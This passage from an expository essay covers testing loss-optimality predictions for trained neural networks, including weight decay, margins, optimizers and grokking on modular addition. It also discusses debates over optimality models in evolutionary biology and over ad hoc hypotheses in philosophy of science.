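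Barron and colleagues caution that leads this large are uncommon in ordinary large-scale training. This rounding matters mainly for small tasks that a network can fit perfectly and then keeps training on for a long time. Loss-optimality models also work best on these tasks.

### Computing the target before seeing the weights

A finite-time target is a prediction only if the modeller computes it from the training procedure before looking at the trained weights. Barron and colleagues did this for the final lead of the correct answer under AdamW with weight decay. The gradient shrinks roughly as $e^{-m}$ as the lead $m$ grows. Adam's normalization compensates for this until the gradient is about as small as the stability constant $\epsilon$ in its denominator. Beyond that point, the steps shrink too, and the decay soon balances them. The lead should therefore level off near

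$$m=\log(1/\epsilon).$$

They trained a small transformer on addition modulo 31 with three values of $\epsilon$. With the corrected code in single precision, the final leads were close to the prediction:

| $\epsilon$ | Predicted lead | Measured lead |
|---|---|---|
| $10^{-8}$ | 18.4 | 17.9 |
| $10^{-12}$ | 27.6 | 27.4 |
| $10^{-16}$ | 36.8 | 36.8 |

With the standard code, the leads were only 13.0, 15.1 and 12.7, because all three predictions lie above the rounding threshold of 16.6. The formula also correctly implies that the standard code should settle without jumps when $\epsilon$ is $10^{-7}$ or larger. A prediction that holds over eight orders of magnitude and also identifies where it should fail is unlikely to be right by accident. It does not cover which features the network learns.

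One can always compute the final weights by repeating the run with the same seed, but by the triviality argument such a model explains nothing. A useful target must be predictable from fewer facts. In the three-weight example, a modeller who doesn't know the starting weights can still predict the expected squared distance from $(1,1,1)$ across runs. If each weight starts at an independent random value with variance $\sigma^2$, this distance is about $2\sigma^2e^{-2\lambda t}$ once the network fits its example. With $\lambda=0.01$, it is about $0.27\sigma^2$ at $t=100$, which one can check by training many networks.

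The modeller also has to state the stopping time and the solution expected at that time. Suppose someone predicts the weights $(1,1,1)$, finds $(1.73, 0.63, 0.63)$ at $t=100$, and explains that training hadn't finished. The explanation is correct in this case, but it would also have fit almost any other weights that add up to 3. To make a finite-time prediction, the modeller has to use the starting weights and $\lambda$ to calculate the expected weights at $t=100$, or at $t=200$ if training continues.

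## Choosing among the four objectives for a given training run

A modeller choosing among the four objectives for a trained network needs to know which ones the training run could have reached and where their predictions differ. For a classifier with two weights, we can calculate all the predictions exactly.

### One classifier under every objective

The classifier outputs yes when $w_1x_1+w_2x_2$ is positive. Its two training examples are $(1,0)$ and $(0,4)$, both labelled yes, so the correct answers lead by $w_1$ and $4w_2$. The exponential loss behaves like cross-entropy for large leads and is easier to solve:

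$$L(w)=e^{-w_1}+e^{-4w_2}.$$

Both weights start at zero. The quantity to predict is the ratio $w_1/w_2$, which determines the output for every new input as long as both weights are positive.

As with cross-entropy on separable data, the unregularized loss has no minimum and allows every positive ratio.

With the penalty $(\lambda/2)(w_1^2+w_2^2)$, there is a single best pair of weights. Setting both derivatives to zero gives

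$$w_1e^{w_1}=\frac{1}{\lambda},\qquad 4w_2\,e^{4w_2}=\frac{16}{\lambda}.$$

For $\lambda=0.001$ the weights are 5.25 and 1.91, and for $\lambda=10^{-6}$ they are 11.38 and 3.49.

The smallest weights that make both leads at least 1 maximize the L2 margin. They are $w_1=1$ and $w_2=1/4$, a ratio of 4.

For the finite-time target, gradient flow follows $dw_1/dt=e^{-w_1}$ and $dw_2/dt=4e^{-4w_2}$. Starting from zero, the solutions are $w_1=\log(1+t)$ and $w_2=\tfrac14\log(1+16t)$, so

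$$\frac{w_1}{w_2}=\frac{4\log(1+t)}{\log(1+16t)}.$$

Sign descent has a different finite-time target. Increasing either weight always lowers the loss, so every step adds the same amount to both and the ratio is always 1.

| Objective | Setting | $w_1/w_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Unregularized loss | | Any positive number |
| Loss with L2 penalty | $\lambda=0.001$ | 2.75 |
| | $\lambda=10^{-6}$ | 3.26 |
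| Maximum L2 margin | | 4 |
| Finite time, gradient flow | $t=10$ | 1.89 |
| | $t=1{,}000$ | 2.85 |
| | $t=10^6$ | 3.33 |
| Finite time, sign descent | Any $t$ | 1 |

A measured ratio of 2.75 would not identify the objective, because the penalized optimum has this ratio and gradient flow without a penalty passes through it at about $t=430$. The L2 norm of the weights distinguishes the two cases, since it is 5.59 at the penalized optimum and 6.46 at that point in gradient flow. A ratio near 4 would not identify which norm the margin uses, because the margin normalized by the sum of absolute weights is also largest there. If the margin is normalized by the largest absolute weight instead, every ratio from 1 to 4 gives the same maximal margin. Sign descent's margin objective alone therefore does not predict that it ends at a ratio of 1, which results from the path it takes.

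### Before looking at the trained weights

Most of the choice can come from the code and the training logs:

1. Read the optimizer, the weight decay and the number of steps from the code.
2. Calculate how much the decay has shrunk the starting weights.
3. Check whether the weight norm and the normalized margin are still changing.
4. Calculate what each remaining objective predicts.
5. Write down where the predictions differ, and only then examine the solution.

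The first step requires knowing the weight decay setting as well as the optimizer's name. *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking* (2026) describes transformers trained on modular addition for up to 150,000 epochs using AdamW with weight decay set to zero. The penalized objective is therefore not a candidate for those runs, however long they last.

The effect of nonzero weight decay depends on the optimizer. Plain gradient descent with decay leads towards the L2-penalized optimum. Xie and Li proved that AdamW without noise leads towards the best weights under a limit of $1/\lambda$ on each weight's magnitude. In the classifier with $\lambda=0.1$, the L2 penalty gives a weight ratio of 1.86, while AdamW puts both weights at 10, a ratio of 1. Some code instead uses Adam with *coupled* decay, which adds $\lambda w$ to the gradient before Adam computes its running averages. *Grokking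 Can Be Steered* (2026) contrasts this method with AdamW.

The modeller also has to count steps, since an epoch may contain many. *Thermodynamic Weight Decay* (2026) reports experiments that train on half of the 9,409 addition problems modulo 97, in batches of 512. Each epoch then has about ten steps, so 4,000 epochs are roughly 40,000 steps.

### How much the decay can have done

In gradient descent and AdamW, decay multiplies every weight by $1-\eta\lambda$ at each step, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. After $T$ steps, the share of the starting weights that survives the decay is

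$$(1-\eta\lambda)^T\approx e^{-\eta\lambda T}.$$

With $\eta=0.001$, $\lambda=0.01$ and $T=10{,}000$, this factor is 0.90, so the decay has had little effect so far. For the classifier, these settings take training to $t=10$. The penalized optimum has a ratio of 2.40, but the trained ratio is still about 1.89, the same to two decimals as without any decay. A modeller who read $\lambda=0.01$ in the code and derived the penalized optimum would therefore predict the wrong weights, even though the loss was right.

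With $\lambda=1$ and $T=40{,}000$, the factor is about $4\times10^{-18}$, effectively zero. Nanda and colleagues used these settings for their transformer and trained it on all the training data at every step. By their account, the network memorized the training problems by about step 1,400, when the factor was 0.25. It then built the sine-wave mechanism until about step 9,400, when the factor was 0.00008, and removed the memorized solution by about step 14,000. A finite-time target would therefore suit a run stopped at step 1,400, but a model of the final network has to account for weight decay.

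The L2 penalty may not be the right way to model weight decay in this run, because the optimizer was AdamW. The alternative is Xie and Li's limit, which for $\lambda=1$ allows no weight with magnitude above 1. To judge whether the run should stay within that limit, the modeller needs one more setting from the code, $\beta_2$. At PyTorch's default of 0.999, $\eta\lambda$ equals $1-\beta_2$, but with the default $\beta_1$, Xie and Li's finite-run bound requires $\eta\lambda$ to be much smaller. Noise also matters, though perhaps less than expected. In Xie and Li's language experiment, the largest weight still approached the limit when each batch contained half of the training data.

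Many runs change the learning rate during training. *Straight to Zero* (Bergsma, Dey and colleagues, 2025) handles this by multiplying the factors $1-\eta_t\lambda$ for all the steps, which gives nearly the same result as using the average learning rate. A rate that falls linearly to zero averages half its starting value, so a product that would be $e^{-10}$ at a constant rate becomes $e^{-5}$.

*How to set AdamW's weight decay as you scale model and dataset* (2024) interprets the same quantity another way. AdamW's weights are a moving average of past updates with a timescale of about $1/(\eta\lambda)$ steps, which is ten times the length of the shorter run above.

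The factor is only a guide because, as Bergsma and colleagues note, the moving-average picture doesn't account for how each update depends on the current weights. The classifier with $\lambda=0.001$ has a factor of 0.37 at $t=1{,}000$, yet it has already reached its penalized optimum, because the loss also pulls both weights back when they fall short. The factor is most accurate for directions that don't affect the loss, such as the differences between the three weights in Musat's addition example. It doesn't apply to Adam with coupled decay, where the running averages rescale the decay separately for each weight.

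### Whether training is still moving

A small, flat training loss is poor evidence that the weights have settled. Soudry and colleagues trained a convolutional network on images without any penalty. Between epochs 2,000 and 4,000, the training error was zero and the training loss was at most 0.0001, but the weight norm rose from 25.9 to 27.5. The validation loss would also have been misleading, since it rose from 0.52 to 1.18 over the whole run while the validation error fell from 12.4% to 8.9%.

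The weight norm and the normalized margin are better measures, provided that the modeller compares checkpoints that differ by a factor of ten or so in training time, rather than the last few hundred steps. Under gradient flow, the classifier's ratio moves only from 2.85 to 2.87 between $t=1{,}000$ and $t=1{,}100$, which would look flat on a graph, but it reaches 3.07 by $t=10{,}000$.

The normalized margin can be close to its maximum before the weights are close to the maximum-margin direction. At $t=1{,}000$ the classifier has 97% of the largest possible L2 margin, but its ratio is 2.85 instead of 4. Because the margin changes very little near its peak, a modeller should use it to detect movement rather than to measure distance.

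Both quantities come from the trained weights, so checking them reveals a little about the result that the model is supposed to predict. In a large network they reveal little about the features, but in the classifier they are almost enough to work out the ratio, so it would be safer to have a script report only the percentage change.

Gronich and Vardi derived how fast the loss eventually falls when Adam trains a homogeneous network with more than one layer, at a constant learning rate and with no stability constant. The rate depends almost entirely on $\beta_2$. With $\beta_2=0.999$, the loss should halve about every 1,400 steps, whatever the learning rate. If the logged loss doesn't fall at this rate, the run has probably not reached the stage that their margin results describe. If the loss does fall at this rate and the network has more than two layers, no fixed norm can define the margin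 objective, so the maximum L2 margin is not a sound default.

### Recording where the predictions differ

In *Position*, Diaz-Rodriguez (2026) recommends that researchers commit to a *signature*, a measurable pattern that should appear if an idea is right, and name a setting that should change the pattern and a negative control that should leave it unchanged. One example is the preference for large margins, whose signature is a normalized margin that keeps rising after the training error reaches zero.

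A rise in the classifier's normalized L2 margin is too weak a signature to choose among the four objectives. The margin also rises on the way to the penalized optimum, and the finite-time target predicts the same rise. The rise excludes only sign descent, which keeps the margin at 0.71. Choosing among the other three objectives requires a signature that differs among them.

Suppose the code uses plain gradient descent with $\lambda=0.001$ and stops at $t=1{,}000$. At the penalized optimum, the ratio would be 2.75 and the norm 5.59. If the decay had no effect, the ratio would be 2.85 and the norm 7.32. The ratios differ by 4% and the norms by 31%, so the norm is the quantity to record. For modular addition, the presence of sine waves would, like the ratio, be a poor choice, because the wave networks beat the lookup table under both norms we compared. The number of frequencies is more informative,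 because the five-frequency and 35-frequency networks rank differently under the two norms.

### Changing the decay

If the recorded predictions are too close to tell apart, new training runs can separate them. These are the ratios that three candidates predict for the classifier:

| Run | L2 penalty | Gradient flow, decay negligible | Maximum L2 margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\lambda=0.001$, $t=1{,}000$ | 2.75 | 2.85 | 4 |
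| Raise $\lambda$ to 0.01 | 2.40 | 2.85 | 4 |
| Train to $t=10{,}000$ | 2.75 | 3.07 | 4 |

If the ratio fell to 2.40 when $\lambda$ rose, that would support the penalized objective, but if it stayed at 2.85, that would mean the model should not include the decay.

In larger networks, changing $\lambda$ can affect both the solution that training approaches and the time it takes to get there. The clearest data on timing come from *The Geometry of Multi-Task Grokking* (2026), where transformers learned modular addition and multiplication together, using AdamW with a learning rate of 0.001:

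| $\lambda$ | Steps until addition generalized | $\eta\lambda T$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 13,333 | 13.3 |
| 0.5 | 16,267 | 8.1 |
| 0.3 | 28,467 | 8.5 |
| 0.2 | 45,167 | 9.0 |
| 0.1 | 97,967 | 9.8 |

The step counts are averages over three seeds. Without decay, the networks never generalized. As $\lambda$ falls from 0.5 to 0.1, the waiting time grows sixfold while $\eta\lambda T$ changes by only about a fifth, as expected if the decay mainly sets the timescale. At $\lambda=1$, generalization takes longer than this inverse relation predicts. *Omnigrok* (2022) tested the same relation on the setup of Nanda and colleagues and also found exceptions. Very strong decay seemed to interfere with optimization, and with very weak decay the networks generalized sooner than expected.

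A large $\eta\lambda T$ does not guarantee that a network will generalize. When Nanda and colleagues trained a network on addition modulo 53 with $\lambda=1$, it never generalized, although $\eta\lambda T$ reached 40. The network did generalize with $\lambda=5$. They suspect that a smaller table of problems can be memorized with smaller weights, so only a stronger penalty favours the general solution. If so, raising $\lambda$ changed the solution that training was heading toward, and training longer at $\lambda=1$ would not have helped.

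A fair comparison therefore uses runs with different $\lambda$ but the same $\eta\lambda T$. If they end in the same solution, $\lambda$ affects only the timing. Otherwise, the objective has to include the value of $\lambda$.

One can also change the weight decay partway through a run, which keeps the starting weights and earlier training the same. *Thermodynamic Weight Decay* reports a transformer that was still at chance on unseen problems when its decay rose from 0.1 to 1.0 at epoch 3,049. It generalized 284 epochs later, while an unchanged run remained at chance through epoch 4,000. I estimate ten steps per epoch, which puts $\eta\lambda T$ at only about 1.8 when the first network generalized. This is far below the values in the table, so a threshold from one setup can't be applied to another.

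### Training longer

Training ten times longer shows whether a solution has settled or is still drifting. If the weights don't change, the run has reached a stationary point, which may be the penalized optimum, a frozen network or the result of rounding. If the norm grows and the ratio slowly rises, as it does from 2.85 to 3.07 in the table above, the finite-time target describes the run better, even if the maximum margin is the correct limit.

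The extra steps have to be large enough to affect the result. Bergsma and colleagues favour schedules in which the learning rate falls to zero, and continuing such a run at its final rate would leave the weights unchanged. The modeller therefore has to stretch the whole schedule or restart the learning rate.

For separable data, varying the step size can test the predicted limit faster than training for longer. *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2018) studies step sizes that vary during training as a way to approach the maximum margin faster. In the classifier, dividing each small step by the current loss rescales the movement of both weights equally, so the path stays the same, but the ratio reaches about 3.89 after 100 units of time, compared with 2.50 for ordinary gradient flow. If a network's solution keeps moving towards the maximum-margin prediction with this scaling,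 the limit is probably right and the original run was too short.

### Changing the optimizer

Replacing gradient descent with sign descent changes the classifier's ratio to 1, even with the same data and loss. Soudry and colleagues showed a similar effect on a small dataset after multiplying one of the two inputs by 20. Gradient descent moved toward the maximum L2 margin, but Adam had not reached it after two million epochs.

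Adam can behave differently from sign descent in this test because its steps shrink when the gradient falls faster than its running average of squared gradients can follow. If a weight's gradient shrinks by a small fraction $r$ per step, Adam's step is about $\eta\sqrt{1-2r/(1-\beta_2)}$. In the classifier, $r$ is the speed of $w_1$ for the first weight and four times the speed of $w_2$ for the second. With $\beta_2=0.999$ and no stability constant, the long-run ratio of the first weight's speed to the second's is about 1.03 at a learning rate of $10^{-5}$ and about 3.4 at $10^{-3}$. Anyone who switches to Adam should therefore try more than one learning rate before attributing the result to a norm.

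The form of the decay can matter as much as the optimizer. *Grokking Can Be Steered* reports that in networks trained on addition modulo 31 with coupled decay, a measure of how evenly the neurons shared the computation had fallen to between 0.59 and 0.67 by the time the networks generalized. When only the decay was rescaled, by a different factor for each neuron, the measure was 0.993 at the end of training and no neuron was close to unused.

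If a feature stays the same when the optimizer changes, it probably comes from the task, the architecture or something else the runs share. If the feature changes, the loss alone is not enough to predict it, and the loss-optimality model has to include the specific optimizer's norm or path.

### Starting at the derived optimum

A more direct test would be to set the weights to the derived optimum and see whether training moves them away from it. I have not seen this done in this form.

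The classifier's penalized optimum at $\lambda=0.001$ passes this test when the decay is on, because the gradient of the penalized loss is zero there. With the decay off, the norm of the weights rises again, from 5.59 to about 7.49 over the next 1,000 units of time.

The result is harder to interpret for a maximum-margin prediction. Suppose gradient flow without decay starts at $(8,2)$, in the maximum-margin direction. Both leads are 8, but the second example's input is longer, so $w_2$ at first grows four times as fast as $w_1$. The ratio falls from 4 to about 3.16 by $t=10{,}000$, then starts to rise. The gap between the two leads settles at $\log 16$, and the ratio approaches 4 only because both leads keep growing. Leaving the derived direction therefore doesn't refute a maximum-margin limit unless the weights also fail to return to that direction. A finite-time target isn't predicted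 to be a point where the weights stay, so this test can't count against it.

If training stays at the derived optimum, that optimum is a stationary point. Adding a little noise to the weights shows whether it is also stable. Neither result shows that training from random weights would reach it.

For modular addition, the most informative starting point for training might be the rival solution, a lookup table. A modeller could build the table by hand in a network with at least 10,082 neurons at $p=71$, add some noise, and train the network with the usual weight decay. If the weights moved to sine waves, the objective would favour the waves even when the network is wide enough to hold the table. If the table survived, it would be at least a local optimum, and the path that training takes would have to be the reason ordinary runs of that width don't find it.

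## Changing the model after a failed prediction

Richard Lewontin thought that biologists rescued their optimality models too easily. His example, which Maynard Smith quotes in *Optimization Theory in Evolution*, was Gordon Orians and Nolan Pearson's study of what size of prey a parent bird should carry back to its nest. Small prey provide little food per trip, so a parent should wait for something large. The birds took prey that was larger than a random sample of what was available, but smaller than the model predicted. The proposed explanation was that a parent also has to return often enough to guard the nest from predators, which leaves less time to search.

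Lewontin thought this was typical. The modeller counts the shift towards larger prey as support for the model, then explains the remaining discrepancy by assuming that the birds have a second problem to solve. Lewontin argued that if a modeller can always add another problem, every observation confirms adaptation and none can refute it.

A made-up example shows how much freedom the extra constraint gives. Suppose the flight out and back takes 4 minutes and finding an item of size $E$ takes $E^2/4$ minutes. A parent that carries one item per trip delivers

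$$\frac{E}{4+E^2/4}$$

units of food per minute. This is highest at size 4, with trips of 8 minutes. If the birds actually bring home items of size 3, we can suppose that they have to be back within 6.25 minutes, and size 3 becomes optimal. If they had brought items of size 2, a limit of 5 minutes would have worked equally well. Some limit fits every size between 0 and 4. No limit explains prey larger than 4, though, so the nest-guarding model by itself is not irrefutable. Lewontin's charge applies to a modeller who would have proposed a different constraint if the prey had been too large.

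Gould and Lewontin (1979), in *The spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian paradigm*, extended the charge to a whole research tradition. They argued that biologists in this tradition divide an organism into traits, propose an adaptive story for each, and explain any imperfection in a trait only as a trade-off with some other adaptive demand, so even imperfection becomes a result of adaptation. For example, biologists had explained the zigzag edge of some clam shells as a way of strengthening the shell, and later as a sieve that keeps out large particles. Gould and Lewontin allowed that the newer explanation might be right, but they objected that biologists responded to the failure of one adaptive story only by looking for another, and accepted the new one because it was plausible. They wanted biologists to consider alternatives such as chance changes in gene frequencies and side effects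 of selection on other traits.

Pierce and Ollason (1987), in *Eight reasons why optimal foraging theory is a complete waste of time*, went further, arguing that optimization theory is the wrong tool for studying the products of evolution and that nobody should expect animals to be optimal. If they are right, more careful revision won't help. But most of the dispute has been about the weaker criticism, under which some revisions could still be legitimate.

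### What Maynard Smith allowed

Maynard Smith replied that Lewontin had misidentified the hypothesis under test. Orians and Pearson were testing a specific model in which a parent's choice of prey depends only on how fast it can deliver food. The prey sizes counted against that model but did not test whether selection produces adaptations in general.

On this view, Orians and Pearson were entitled to add nest guarding to their model, but they could not have claimed that the same prey sizes confirmed the revision, because those data had suggested it and would have fitted it whether or not guarding mattered. Maynard Smith proposed a further test. If guarding causes the discrepancy, the original model should fit better in species less exposed to predators.

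A more distant feeding ground provides another test in the example above. If the flight takes 5 minutes instead of 4, the best prey size without guarding rises from 4 to about 4.5, because a longer journey makes it worth searching longer. With a limit of 6.25 minutes, it falls from 3 to about 2.2, because the bird has less time left to search. The two models predict changes in opposite directions, so they can be told apart without knowing the exact limit.

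A modeller can also blame a mismatch on *evolutionary lag*, meaning that the environment has changed and the population has not yet adapted. Gannets, for example, lay one egg, but a pair can often raise two chicks when given a second egg. Perhaps they evolved to lay one because food was scarcer in the past. Maynard Smith accepted lag as an explanation only with independent evidence of a recent change in the environment. For gannets, that would mean evidence about past food supplies that doesn't come from their clutch size. For a neural network, the equivalent explanation is that training hadn't finished, and the equivalent evidence is a log showing that the weights were still moving in the predicted direction.

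Maynard Smith's reply doesn't answer one part of Lewontin's complaint. If biologists replace every refuted optimality model with another, they never conclude that a trait isn't optimal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Adaptationism* distinguishes two attitudes to a mismatch between model and data. An *empirical adaptationist* believes that selection explains most traits almost by itself, and so responds by building a new model of selection. A *methodological adaptationist* looks for adaptation first because it seems the most efficient way to find a trait's causes, but may conclude from a mismatch that selection had little influence. Only the second attitude allows repeated failures to count against optimality.

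### A test that optimality can fail

Orzack and Sober wanted the optimality of a trait to be a possible conclusion of research instead of its starting point. In *Optimality Models and the Test of Adaptationism*, they distinguish three claims about a trait:

- U: selection played some role in its evolution.
- I: selection was an important cause.
- O: selection is a sufficient explanation, and the trait is locally optimal.

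Each claim implies the ones before it. The difference between U and I is easiest to see in a population of effective size $N$, where one variant of a gene has a small advantage $s$ over another. If $2Ns$ is much smaller than 1, chance has a much larger effect than selection. A population of 50 with $s=0.001$ is an example, since $2Ns=0.1$. Selection occurs, so U is true, but ignoring it hardly affects a prediction of the average trait, so I is false. In a population of 500 with the same $s$, $2Ns=1$ and a prediction has to include both selection and chance, so I is true but O is false. In a population of 50,000, $2Ns=100$ and chance matters much less, so O becomes a serious possibility.

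The usual way of testing an optimality model can't distinguish I from O. Most studies that Orzack and Sober examined tested only whether the data followed a predicted trend, for example whether a brood contained more daughters than sons. A trend in the predicted direction is evidence that selection pushed the trait that way, but it doesn't show that the trait reached the optimum. For example, the preference for large prey in Orians and Pearson's birds supports I at most.

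Orzack and Sober therefore require a model's quantitative predictions to fit the data by a statistical standard that the investigator states in advance. To show why the standard is needed, they point to three publications that assessed the same sex-ratio data from John Werren's study of *Nasonia* wasps. One described the model's precision as incredible, another drew attention to how closely the data fitted, and the third reported a great deal of scatter.

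Even with a numerical standard, investigators must choose which test to use. Most models of local mate competition predict no sons for an isolated mother. A standard goodness-of-fit test divides each squared error by the expected number, so if she has a single son, the discrepancy is infinite. The same model can pass a test based on the correlation between predicted and observed sex ratios. Orzack and Sober don't claim to have a general solution, but they ask investigators to state which test they used so that others can apply it.

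Their second requirement is that individuals fit the prediction equally well. Suppose a model predicts that half of all nesting attempts should involve digging a new nest and half taking over an existing one. A population in which every female does both equally often would match this average, but so would one in which half the females always dig and the other half never do. If the model says that each female should mix the two behaviours, only the first population supports O.

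Orzack and Sober looked at hundreds of studies and found only two sets with the data and analyses needed to check both requirements. One set covered a digger wasp whose females either dig a nest or enter another female's, making about a dozen such decisions in a six-week life. In New Hampshire, the number of each kind of decision matched the model well: chance alone would produce a discrepancy at least as large as the one observed more than 40% of the time (test statistic 0.608, one degree of freedom). The females also didn't differ significantly from one another, so Orzack and Sober accepted O for this population. The same model failed for a population in Michigan.

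The New Hampshire result is less decisive than it sounds, because only fairly large differences between females would show up. A female with an even chance of digging each time will quite often dig on only four of twelve occasions, or on eight. Orzack and Sober themselves warn that taking too few measurements makes individuals look more alike and so favours the optimality model.

The other set of studies compared twelve strains of *Nasonia vitripennis*, each descended from a single female. One comparison measured how closely each strain's sex ratios followed the predicted ones as the number of other mothers varied. Perfect agreement would give a correlation of 1, and the confidence interval of the measured correlation had to reach at least 0.95. No strain met this standard. Most but not all followed the predicted trend, and the strains differed significantly in how well they fitted. The conclusion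 was that I is true of these sex ratios and that the evidence doesn't support O.

Orzack and Sober accept that a modeller may have misunderstood the constraints, but they want an independent reason for the new ones, and they want the revised model to remove the differences in fit between individuals. In the case of the nesting birds, a single time limit that reproduces the average prey size isn't enough. If some parents bring large prey and others small, the differences should match how long each can safely leave its nest. For networks, the equivalent test is to compare the derived optimum with each trained network, not only with the average over seeds.

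### The objection about time

Brandon and Rausher (1996), in *Testing adaptationism*, objected to both the claim and the test. One problem is that whether selection is a sufficient explanation depends on how far back the explanation goes. Suppose a population contains three variants of a trait. The best disappears by chance while it is still rare, and then selection spreads the second best. Selection alone explains the outcome if the explanation starts after the best variant is lost, but an explanation that starts earlier also needs chance to account for that loss. Brandon and Rausher proposed starting when all the relevant variants exist in the lineage, which would make O false in this case.

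They also objected that local optimality is a separate claim from the sufficiency of selection, so a test of selection's importance shouldn't rely on optimality models. Orzack and Sober had already answered part of this objection in their 1994 article, where they point out that selection can act alone without producing an optimal trait, and explain that claim O includes optimality because this is what adaptationists usually mean. They published a direct reply in 1996, *How to Formulate and Test Adaptationism*. Sober's shorter definitions of adaptationism, from 1998 and 2000, don't mention local optimality.

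The dispute about time affects the general thesis more than it affects any one model. Orzack and Sober suggested that 40 or 50 suitable studies might settle whether adaptationism is true, and that 45 successes out of 50 would be enough to accept it. Zhang (2022), in *Empirical adaptationism revisited*, accepts Brandon and Rausher's remedy for a single trait but argues that the results can't then be added up. A model of how laboratory bacteria came to feed on citrate would start in about 2003, while a model of how coelacanths adapted their vision to deep water might cover 200 million years, so counting each as one success has no clear meaning. Zhang also notes that 28 years after Orzack and Sober proposed the test, biologists had not carried it out.

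A further difficulty is that adding a constraint changes what a model explains. Novick, in *One Kind of Adaptationism*, points out that "why did this trait evolve?" can mean "why this trait and not the other available ones?" or "why this trait and not ones that were unavailable?" We can use an optimality model to answer only the first question, because the model excludes unavailable traits before the comparison starts. Adding a constraint after a failed prediction therefore narrows the question as well as improving the answer. The constraint, rather than the objective, then explains why the excluded solution is absent, as with the lookup table for modular addition.

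### Honeybees with part-filled crops

In research on honeybees, changing the criterion led to further evidence. A forager carries nectar in her *crop*, a pouch that she empties at the hive. If she is trying to deliver energy as fast as possible and the flowers don't run out, a simple model predicts that she will fill her crop before flying back. But bees often leave with the crop only partly full.

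In *Honeybees Maximize Efficiency by Not Filling Their Crop* (1985), Paul Schmid-Hempel, Alejandro Kacelnik and Alasdair Houston proposed including the extra energy a bee uses to fly with nectar. They also compared two criteria, the net energy gained per unit of time and *energetic efficiency*, which is the net energy gained per unit of energy spent. They varied the flying time between artificial flowers, and the bees left after fewer visits when that time was longer. The bees' nectar loads agreed better with efficiency than with net energy gained per unit of time.

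A simplified model shows why the criteria differ. Let an unloaded bee spend one unit of energy per second in flight, and let the nectar from each flower raise this cost by 1%. If the hive is $T$ seconds away, the flowers are $\tau$ seconds apart and she visits $n$ of them, the trip costs about

$$2T+\tau n+0.01\,n\left(T+\frac{\tau n}{2}\right).$$

The first two terms are the cost of flying empty, and the last is the cost of carrying the load. Efficiency is highest when the cost per flower is lowest, which gives

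$$n=20\sqrt{\frac{T}{\tau}}.$$

Visiting more flowers spreads the cost of the journey over more nectar, but each addition also has to travel with the bee between all the later flowers. Suppose that each flower contains 1,000 units of energy and the crop holds the nectar of 50 flowers. These illustrative numbers give the following loads:

| Time to hive | Time between flowers | Best load for efficiency | Best load for delivery rate |
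|---|---|---|---|
| 50 s | 12.5 s | 40 flowers | 50 (full) |
| 50 s | 50 s | 20 flowers | 50 (full) |
| 200 s | 50 s | 40 flowers | 50 (full) |

The energy spent carrying nectar could make a partial load best for delivery rate too, but with the values in the second row, this would happen only if the crop could hold nectar from more than 87 flowers.

A bee that maximizes efficiency delivers energy more slowly. In the second row, taking 20 flowers instead of 50 lowers the delivery rate by about 5%. To explain why a bee would do this, Schmid-Hempel and colleagues suggested that flight wears a worker out, so she can fly only a limited amount in her life. If so, her efficiency determines how much energy she brings home in total. For a fixed amount of flight energy, loads of 20 flowers bring in about 8% more than loads of 50. Maximizing efficiency therefore follows from a more basic objective,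 maximizing lifetime delivery, under a limit on total flight.

Evidence for that constraint already existed. In a 1982 study, Neukirch had found that honeybee foragers tend to die after flying a total of about 800 kilometres, and sooner if they fly more each day. Wolf and Schmid-Hempel tested the idea further in *Extra Loads and Foraging Life Span in Honeybee Workers* (1989) by attaching small weights to workers. The heavier weights shortened the bees' lives.

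Schmid-Hempel and colleagues also extended the model to a new variable in 1986, when they used the two criteria to predict how the load depends on travel time and nectar flow. Efficiency again predicted better. In the simplified model, moving the hive four times as far away doubles the load that maximizes efficiency, while a bee that maximizes delivery rate fills her crop at either distance.

The model is still open to question because it assumes that a bee's flight cost depends on what she carries. Moffatt and Núñez reported in 1997 that the oxygen consumption of foraging honeybees depends on how quickly the food source rewards them. If a bee works harder at a rich source, her costs don't depend only on her load, and a modeller who fits the loads without measuring those costs could choose the wrong criterion. Núñez had also suggested that a forager might return early because she can exchange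 information about food with the rest of the colony. Neither point makes the original revision ad hoc, since both come from investigating its claims.

### When a change is ad hoc

In *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, Karl Popper proposed a general test for telling revisions like the honeybee one from mere rescues: an added hypothesis is acceptable only if it makes the theory more testable. Nest guarding with an adjustable time limit fails this test, because the original model predicted one prey size and the new one allows any size up to that one. If the limit is measured instead, the revision passes, because the model again predicts one size and also relates prey size to the danger from predators.

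In *Falsification and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes* (1970), Imre Lakatos called a change to a theory *theoretically progressive* if it predicts a new fact and *empirically progressive* if observation confirms some of what it newly predicts. The same kind of change can meet both standards in one case and only the first in another. In the 1840s, Uranus was not following the path that Newton's theory predicted. Urbain Le Verrier supposed that an unknown planet was pulling on it and calculated where to look, and in 1846 astronomers found Neptune within about a degree of that position. Mercury also deviated from its predicted path, and in 1859 Le Verrier proposed another unseen source of gravity, nearer the sun. Astronomers searched for decades for a planet there, which they called Vulcan, but never found one. General relativity later explained Mercury's orbit by changing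 the law of gravity.

In both proposals, Le Verrier kept the theory by adding an unseen object, and he specified where to look for it. Both were equally acceptable under Popper's rule when he made them, and only the search showed which one was right. A revision that meets the rule is therefore worth testing, but it may still be wrong.

Jarrett Leplin set a stricter standard for calling a hypothesis ad hoc in *The Concept of an Ad Hoc Hypothesis* (1975). In outline, the failed prediction must be the only evidence for the hypothesis, and scientists must not yet have enough reason to accept or reject it. The original theory must also have other problems that the hypothesis leaves unsolved and that, together with the failed prediction, suggest a more basic fault. For example, if the prey model worked for most birds, a proposal about nest guarding would be an ordinary conjecture. It would be suspect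 if the model were also wrong about where the birds search and when they give up, and guarding explained neither. On this account, a hypothesis can stop being ad hoc when new evidence arrives.

These accounts don't fully explain why it should matter whether a modeller saw the data first, since the model fits the data equally well either way. Christopher Hitchcock and Elliott Sober gave an answer in *Prediction versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting* (2004). A modeller who *accommodates* data builds the model with the data already in hand, and can *overfit* by adding detail until the model fits accidental features of the sample that won't recur. Someone who predicts the data in advance can't overfit them, so a successful prediction is evidence that the model has captured features that are more likely to recur.

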